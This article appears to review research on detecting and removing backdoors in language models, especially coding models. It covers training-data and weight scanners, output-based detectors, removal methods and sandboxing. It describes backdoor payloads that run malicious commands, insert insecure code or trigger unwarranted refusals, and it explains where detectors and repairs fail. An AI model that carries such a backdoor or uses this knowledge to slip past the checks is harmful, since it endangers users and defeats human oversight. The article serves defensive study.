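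Test scores are not much help either. *ToxScreen* covers roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, none with a code payload. On average, their accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%, which might make a careful tester suspicious. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, some poisoned models did better than the clean one. For summarising code, one poisoned model scored 18.69, compared with 17.69 for the clean model.

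Cruder backdoors do more damage to a model's normal performance. In *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025) built nine backdoored code models that scored 13.7% lower on clean requests, on average, than matching clean models.

### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples themselves. One well-known method, spectral signatures, relies on the fact that a model turns every input into a vector as it processes it. Examples that share a trigger tend to shift this vector in the same direction. The method has four steps:

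1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the vector R(x) for each example x.
2. Subtract the average vector R̄ from each, and find the direction v along which the examples differ most.
3. Give each example an outlier score, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Versions for code usually combine the scores from ten directions. Le and colleagues suspected that researchers had copied this setting without checking it, so they tried 28 settings against nine attacks. They used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older code models. The payload was a fixed sentence that replaced the correct summary of a function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining, first with the usual setting and then with the best one. The poison rates are shares of the training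 examples.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inserted code every time | 0% → 0% | 98.3% → 28.1% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Inserted code that varies at random | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Names changed to suit each program | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39.0% → 13.7% |

The improvements are large, but the researchers found the best setting by retraining the model and measuring the backdoor each time, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. The best setting also depended on the poison rate, which a defender doesn't know. Using ten or more directions worked far better at a rate of 1%, while one to three worked slightly better at the higher rates. Le and colleagues suggest judging a setting by how much of the remaining data is clean, since this predicts the final result better than the share of poison removed. Calculating either figure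 requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so these measures are more useful to researchers than to someone with a suspicious dataset.

Removing nearly all the poison may not be enough. In the test where 5% of examples were poisoned, with the same inserted code every time, the best setting removed about 97% of the poison and left a dataset that was 99.83% clean. The backdoor still worked in 28.1% of triggered tests. The method also discards a lot of good data. The tests removed 10% or 15% of all examples, so at a poison rate of 1%, at least nine in ten of the discarded examples were clean. This did little harm, as the best settings changed the summarising score by about one point at most.

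A short test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights, was less encouraging. At a poison rate of 1%, the improved settings cut the success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but left the third at 100%. These rates are all multiples of one eighth, so the test may have used very few triggered inputs. Le and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over from summarising code to generating it.

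### Searching the weights with Microsoft's scanner

People who download a model get its weights but rarely its training data. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that needs only the model's files. The paper behind it, *The Trigger in the Haystack* by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes how the scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from what the model has memorized.

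Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce them. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its words. Depending on the group of models tested, an average of 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.

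The scanner groups similar texts, takes the largest group and keeps the strings that recur in it. It then searches this short list instead of every possible phrase.

**It scores each candidate.** The scanner puts each candidate x in front of ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low total makes x a likely trigger.

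- A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on one token when processing another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. On a chart of attention between tokens, this makes a pattern of two triangles. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so it is low for a real trigger.
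- H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, averaged over the first tokens of the answer. It falls towards zero when the model is nearly certain what to write, as it is when it produces a fixed payload.
- D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. A trigger makes the normal answer much less likely.

The scanner tries the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers that contain vulnerable code.

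The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one model with 8 billion weights, the scanner's best candidate looked almost nothing like the trigger but set off the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. One payload was a fixed output, a hostile sentence repeated many times, and the other was insecure code.

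| Payload | Model | Weights | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
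| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

For the fixed sentence, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In three of the five misses, the best candidate was a piece of the payload rather than the trigger. The scanner's automatic test failed in these cases, but a person reading the candidate would probably have become suspicious.

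Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and calls the results for open-ended insecure code promising but early. The evidence for the scanner's five detections out of six on insecure code is much weaker than the evidence for its 36 out of 41 on fixed responses. The paper reports results for clean models only on the fixed-response test, so it gives no false-alarm rate for insecure code. In one of the five successes, the candidate trigger was a fragment of database code that bore little resemblance to the real one. It more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers, but a similar fragment might do the same to a clean model.

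A working trigger does not prove that somebody planted it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies "natural" backdoors, which appear in normally trained code models without poisoning. A natural backdoor is still a weakness, but a scanner finding one does not justify accusing the publisher.

The scanner also used different values of γ and δ for the two payloads. A defender who didn't know which payload to expect would have to run it with both settings, which seems manageable. A bigger concern is that other backdoors may not leak as readily. Half of the fixed-sentence models' fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. Hu and colleagues' poison made up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, and much clean training followed.

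*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step, the first in Microsoft's scanner, on a backdoor whose trigger was the subject and tone of a message rather than a set phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that the leaking step may produce very little when there is no exact phrase to memorise, though the paper did not test the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues also had limited success with a different method, which works backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. It worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

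### Comparing the weights with the original

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. In Bulut's tests, when the trigger appeared, the backdoored models wrote code that sent its web requests to a different address. A script compared the original and fine-tuned weights and made a one-page list of the tokens that the changes affected most. A language model then read the list along with a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose.

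The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the changed address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%, which is a much more reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate than one based on 13 clean models. But these models had only 270 million weights. In a follow-up on models with 1 billion weights, it caught 9 of 9 backdoored models and flagged none of 27 clean ones. When the addresses or requests were changed in other ways, results ranged from 14 of 16 caught to none of 12. The method found none of 48 backdoored adapters.

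Bulut got better results with a simpler comparison, running the original and the altered model on six example tasks and listing the tokens to which the altered model gave a higher probability than the original did. With this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor seems to have changed the probabilities even when the answers looked normal, and a test that only scores answers would not detect that change.

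### Looking for a part of the answer that keeps coming back

Borana and colleagues propose FreqRank, a method that needs only the model's answers. If a request contains a trigger, the payload should keep appearing however much the rest of the request changes. FreqRank therefore inserts ten different snippets of text or code into the request, one at a time, and collects the ten answers. It finds the strings that the answers have in common, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how many answers contain them. A developer then decides whether any of these strings are malicious.

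The test covered code completion, code generation and code summarising on three base models. For the first two tasks, the payload was one fixed line that would crash the program. Across the nine combinations of task and model, the payload came first on the list 69% of the time and in the top five 98% of the time. With only three variants of each request, it came in the top five 81% of the time. On a backdoored model made by another group, the payload came first in 88% of cases.

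Three of the nine models were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the backdoor in their written instructions, not their weights. This makes little difference to FreqRank, which analyzes only the model's output. A more serious limitation is that all the test requests contained the trigger. The results therefore show that FreqRank can pick out the malicious line once a backdoor has been triggered, but not that it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They also don't show how often a developer would waste time on harmless repeated lines, which are common in ordinary code.

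Once the developer has identified the payload, they can look for the trigger by running FreqRank again on the requests that produced it. Four requests were enough even when half of them did not contain the trigger. The main drawback is speed. A single answer took 12 to 19 seconds on average, so generating ten answers one after another would take two to three minutes. That is acceptable for investigating a suspicious answer but far too slow for checking every suggestion in an autocomplete tool.

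### Watching for too much confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks a single answer while the model is writing it. The method relies on the model having been trained on a fixed payload far more often than on any clean answer. If 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned and training goes through the data three times, the model is trained on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It therefore almost memorizes the payload and writes it with very high confidence in each token. In normal text, its confidence regularly drops where several continuations are plausible.

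ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 99%. It starts again from zero when one falls below that level, and stops the answer if the count goes above ten. The main test used a fixed download-and-run command like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger:

| Model | Test questions | Payloads caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
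|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Social situations | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Chat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | General knowledge | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Social situations | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Chat | 98.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | General knowledge | 94.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion weights | Social situations | 99.8% | 9.4% |
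| DeepSeek, 7 billion weights | Chat | 99.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion weights | General knowledge | 97.7% | 8.7% |

This is strong evidence that ConfGuard detects a fixed command, at least in models of this size. It increased the average time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. But none of the test questions involved programming, and code is full of predictable stretches, such as standard import lines and closing brackets. A model may well write those with over 99% confidence too, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for a coding agent. Even if each step had only a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, the lowest rate in the table, an agent taking 50 steps per task would be interrupted at least once in about half of its tasks, assuming the steps were independent.

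LoRAScan also works while the model is in use, but it checks the request rather than the answer. It detects sudden spikes of activity inside a downloaded adapter. Obidov and Guo (2026) report in *LoRAScan* that it rejected 98.5% of triggered requests. They tested it on 75 adapters, with payloads such as negative comments and unwarranted refusals, but none of the payloads were code.

### Which methods suit which payloads

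The payloads that matter here are a fixed command, a fixed insecure line inside an otherwise normal program, and insecure code that varies with the task. No method has direct test results for all of them:

| Method | What the defender needs | Fixed command | Fixed insecure line | Code that varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and the means to retrain | Mixed results with a fixed sentence | Not tested | Not tested |
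| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Good results with a fixed sentence | Not tested separately | Promising, but only six models and no false-alarm rate |
| Bulut's weight comparison | The weights and a trusted original | Not tested | Good results for a changed web address in very small models | Not tested |
| FreqRank | Answers to a request that contains the trigger | Should work, but not tested | Good results | Unlikely to work without a repeated string |
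| ConfGuard | The probability of each token in the answer | Good results outside programming | Not tested | Unlikely to work if the wording varies |

Both of the scanner's tests may miss a fixed insecure line. The rest of the program still changes from one request to the next, so the answers may not become similar enough for the first test. The second would work only if CodeQL recognises the flaw. FreqRank suits this payload better, though Borana and colleagues note that it may miss a backdoor that removes a line instead of adding one. The removed line could be a security check, for example.

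The signal these methods depend on most is much weaker when the backdoor produces code that varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger made the model's output nearly certain when the payload was a fixed sentence, but only somewhat more predictable when the payload was insecure code. The two-triangle pattern was also weaker for insecure code, because the model still had to read the request to write a suitable program.

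A developer training its own model can use every method in the table. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use all but the first, though comparing weights requires an original model they trust. Customers who use a closed model through an API, a connection that passes requests to the developer's servers, can't inspect its weights or training data. They can use FreqRank, and also ConfGuard if the service reveals token probabilities. Both methods can detect a backdoor only after a trigger has arrived, so neither can establish that a model has no backdoor before a company starts using it.

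An API customer may have other evidence to examine, such as the written reasoning that revealed the backdoors in *Kerkoporta*, but the guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most attacks. These customers have no tested way to detect a backdoor that produces different insecure code for different tasks. They can only check the code for flaws, as they should with any model.

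## Can a backdoor be removed, or its damage limited?

Researchers can often remove a backdoor from a small model, sometimes without knowing its trigger. In tests, the best methods have cut high attack success rates to a few per cent. Few of those tests involved code, though, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that the removal worked. Developers can also restrict what a coding agent can do, which limits the harm if a backdoor makes it run a malicious command, even if nobody has found the backdoor. Those restrictions help much less when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code.

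### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean examples, but these rarely contain the trigger, so the training may not change how the model responds to it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) calls this kind of training "notably ineffective" at removing backdoors when it changes only an adapter. The paper argues that an adapter's changes to the weights are too weak to remove the backdoor.

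A defender who knew the attacker's trigger could train the model to ignore it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) instead plant a second backdoor, whose trigger they know. They first train the suspect model to respond to this new trigger with the kind of misbehaviour they suspect the attacker wanted. Then they train it to behave normally when the new trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, the second step should disable both.

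To see whether backdoors do share a mechanism, they measured how each trigger changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If h(x) is the activation at some layer for an input x, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger, the average change is

change(τ) = average over x of [h(τ(x)) − h(x)].

They compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. Some of this similarity may exist only because the backdoors produced similar answers.

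The main test used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, backdoored to obey harmful requests. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean writing style or a type of sentence structure. The attacks succeeded 55% to 93% of the time before the treatment and 0% to 7% afterwards. After ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, attacks on the Llama model still succeeded 24% to 88% of the time.

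The treatment had little effect on the general quality of the Llama and Qwen models' answers. Mistral's score fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points from about 4.6 out of 10, a larger drop than the paper's summary suggests.

None of these main tests had a code payload. The closest payload to a fixed command was a fixed insult at the start of each reply, which the treatment cut from at least 96% to at most 3%. The bigger obstacle for a coding model is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. When Iwahana and colleagues used an insult as the dummy payload, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Removing a dummy backdoor that runs a command might therefore do little to remove one that leaves out a security check. The researchers suggest planting several dummies at once, which would take more resources and might damage the model.

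*Backdoor Collapse* uses the same basic idea and reports an average success rate of 4.41% after treatment, also without knowing the trigger.

### Breaking the link between trigger and payload

In November 2026, Antipov reported on three new ways to disarm backdoors, which in some tests cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. In one of them, the developer adds several specialised blocks to the model during training, steers the malicious behaviour into one block, and switches that block off before release. In most tests on four model families, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% or less. Because the method works during training, it suits a developer who distrusts a dataset but can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

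*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents the method that assumes the least. Li and Kim first looked for where the backdoor sits in Llama 2, an older open-weight model. Each of its layers combines attention with a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Undoing the changes that poisoning made to attention didn't remove the backdoor, but undoing all the changes to the feed-forward parts did. The backdoor was spread so widely that they had to undo the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive layers to remove it.

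Their removal method has four steps:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune both copies in a pair on the same clean data, but plant a known backdoor in one of them. Use a different backdoor for each pair.
2. Subtract the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's. The unknown backdoor is in both copies, so it should mostly cancel out, leaving the changes that planting a backdoor requires.
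3. Give each component j a score, sⱼ = (average size of its change) + λ × (average similarity of its changes across pairs), where λ sets the weight of the second part.
4. Reset or switch off the components with the highest scores, then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The table shows average success rates over five attacks. In the last column, the defender could change only an adapter.

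| Payload | Model size (weights) | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Li and Kim, whole model | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sentiment | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Changed sentiment | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Unwarranted refusal | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Unwarranted refusal | 13 billion | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

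(The paper prints 84.75% for the undefended model in the last row, but its five results average 87.7%.)

This is good evidence that a defender can weaken a backdoor without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model. The larger model still refused more than a quarter of triggered requests after the whole-model version, so removal was incomplete. The sentiment averages also include attacks that worked less than 5% of the time even before the defense.

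Li and Kim also tested payloads that insert malicious code, on two sizes of CodeLlama, and report results similar to the others. These tests are more relevant to coding models than those with the dummy backdoor. But inserting a recognisable malicious fragment is an easier case than writing a different flaw for each program.

The repair did little harm to the model's ordinary abilities and restored some of what the backdoor had damaged. In the sentiment test on the smaller model, the clean model averaged 66.3% over eight benchmarks and the backdoored one 62.8%. The average rose to 63.5% after the whole-model repair and 66.5% after the adapter-only repair. Scores on school mathematics recovered only partly, from 13.6% to 17.6% after the whole-model repair and 20.9% after the adapter-only repair, while the clean model scored 23.0%.

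### A success rate of zero can hide a leftover backdoor

The remaining method in Antipov's article, also by Li and Kim, removes particular directions from an adapter's weights. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) reproduced it and tested their own simpler version on a payload command that downloads and runs a script.

An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a layer's weights. Fu and Gao add various phrases to ordinary requests, record how each phrase changes the adapter's output, and find the single direction u along which the output changes most. They then replace B with

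B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B,

which deletes whatever the adapter was writing in that direction and leaves the rest. It takes less than five seconds. It also worked when the added phrases were harmless ones such as a polite thank-you, so the defender needn't know the trigger. The adapter can write in only a few directions, and the strongest of them tends to show up whatever phrase is added.

In six of seven setups, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the success rate fell to 0%. In the seventh, it fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%. Fu and Gao's theory predicts that removing one direction will fail when a backdoor is spread evenly over several.

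They then checked whether the backdoor had really gone, by retraining the smallest model on five poisoned examples. The table gives the success rate on 12 test prompts:

| Starting point | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter with one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter repaired by Li and Kim's method | 0% | 91.7–97.2% | 100% |
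| Poisoned adapter after Fu and Gao's stronger repair | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Original model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Model with a harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |

The repaired adapters relearned the attack faster than a clean model learned it, so part of the backdoor must have survived. The practical danger is smaller than the 100% suggests, because anyone able to retrain the model on poisoned examples could plant the same backdoor in the clean one with a second pass. The result matters more as a warning to defenders that a success rate of zero doesn't prove the backdoor is gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that most methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

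Other quick repairs had the same weakness or a worse one. With the method in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a defender can build a patch for a downloaded adapter within 20 seconds. In Fu and Gao's tests, the patch cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% on 1,000 new prompts, but one pass of retraining brought the attack back in full. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, yet its method only cut the success rate from 70.3% to 33.5% on the same prompts. Fu and Gao explain that the method protects directions the model uses for ordinary work, which overlap heavily with the backdoor in a small adapter.

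A backdoor in an adapter can also be removed much more simply, by deleting the adapter. In Fu and Gao's tests, deletion removed the backdoor completely, but the model also lost whatever the adapter had taught it. That loss may be small. On harmless examples, perplexity was 23.3 with the repaired adapter and 24.6 with no adapter, so the repair had preserved very little of value.

### Switching a backdoor off while the model runs

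A defender could also leave the weights alone and use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer each time the model runs, to push it towards or away from a behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built one vector from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random vectors. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

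A steering direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. This casts some doubt on the removal studies' claims that models kept their abilities, where those claims rely on such tests. The sensible check after any repair to a coding model would be to have it write and run programs.

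### Limiting what the agent can do

Four common precautions work without finding the backdoor. The table judges them by how each payload does its harm, since the experiments above didn't compare them:

| Precaution | Harmful command | Malicious code in a program | Insecure code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with few privileges | Limits the damage | Limits the damage during testing, but not after release | Little effect | Setting it up, and tasks that need more access |
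| Human approval of risky actions | Stops commands that the person recognises as harmful | Little effect unless the person reads the code | Little effect | Interruptions |
| Security scanning and code review | Too late if the command has already run | Good chance of catching it | Catches familiar kinds of flaw | Reviewers' time and false alarms |
| Records of data and weights | Can expose a swapped or edited model | The same | The same | Record-keeping, and fewer models to choose from |

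A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that holds only what the agent needs for its task. It can limit the damage from all three payloads in *Kerkoporta*. If the agent works on a copy of the project, the payload that deletes the folder destroys only the copy. The other two, which leak the user's commands and let an attacker connect, need an outside network connection, which the sandbox can block. If the sandbox contains no passwords except a temporary one for a single project, a command that uploads credentials would expose little.

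Cutting off a sandbox's network access is difficult because programming often requires it, for example to download packages. Developers can allow a short list of sites, but they have to maintain the list, and data could leak through any allowed site that accepts uploads. Still, a sandbox also limits the damage from prompt injection and planted scripts like those of the Miasma worm, so a team has reason to use one even if it doesn't believe its model has a backdoor.

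Human approval takes more time than it first appears to. If a developer gives an agent 20 tasks a day and each takes 50 steps, approving every step at ten seconds apiece would take nearly three hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. It makes more sense to ask only about risky actions, such as contacting a new site or deleting files outside the project. An automatic monitor could select which actions need approval. At the 1.73% false-alarm rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day.

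A person can also approve a harmful command because it looks normal, as Hu and colleagues' download-and-run command would during a software setup. A tired developer would probably approve it, but a sandbox would still limit what the script could reach.

### Records, and what official guidance asks for

Records of where a model came from can help users reject some backdoored models before using them. The easiest check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. If the hash of a user's copy matches the publisher's, nobody has swapped or edited the weights since publication, but this doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor.

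The origins of many popular models are harder to trace. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original model's, so a mismatch isn't evidence of a backdoor.

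A user can also audit a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors that work without the original model for comparison. These flagged 91.4% of the models altered by the Lazarus method, but also 9.7% of the models they should have passed, so a flagged model would need a second check before anyone discarded it.

Official guidance recommends much the same measures. NIST's voluntary 2024 profile on secure development of generative AI advises developers to analyse their training and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and to track its origin where possible. It advises anyone who acquires a model, dataset or adapter to verify its integrity and origin, and to scan and test it for malicious content before use. Developers can follow most of this advice today, but testing for malicious content is hard because a model can pass the tests and still have a backdoor whose trigger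 nobody thought to try.

Microsoft recommends several layers of defence, including a secure pipeline for building and deploying models, testing by people who try to break them, and monitoring once they are in use. It concedes that no one can guarantee that a complex system is free of every risk.

### Insecure code passes through most of these limits

A sandbox doesn't need to recognise a trigger, because it applies the same restrictions to every command. But it allows a coding agent to write programs, and the agent can omit an input check without breaking any rule. The team may then release the flawed program outside the sandbox.

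A team then has to rely mainly on scanning and review. These also apply to every change, with or without a trigger, but they have to recognise the flaw itself. Suppose a backdoored model has put the same flaw into 18 functions, and scanning and review together catch 90% of such flaws. If each flaw were caught or missed independently, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the team would almost certainly catch some of the 18, and could then search for the rest.

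The catches probably wouldn't be independent. A scanner with no rule for a flaw will miss it all 18 times, and a reviewer who doesn't know that kind of flaw may too. An attacker who can choose the flaw will prefer one that common tools don't cover. Using two different scanners, or a reviewer who specialises in security, would help more than running the same check twice.

If teams record which model and version wrote each change, and somebody later finds a backdoor in that model, they can re-examine its code instead of everything the company has written. Teams can also restrict what the finished program can access, for example by letting a web page read only the database tables it needs. An attacker who exploits a flaw the model inserted would then get only what the program is allowed to reach, but for a bank's login system that may be nearly everything.
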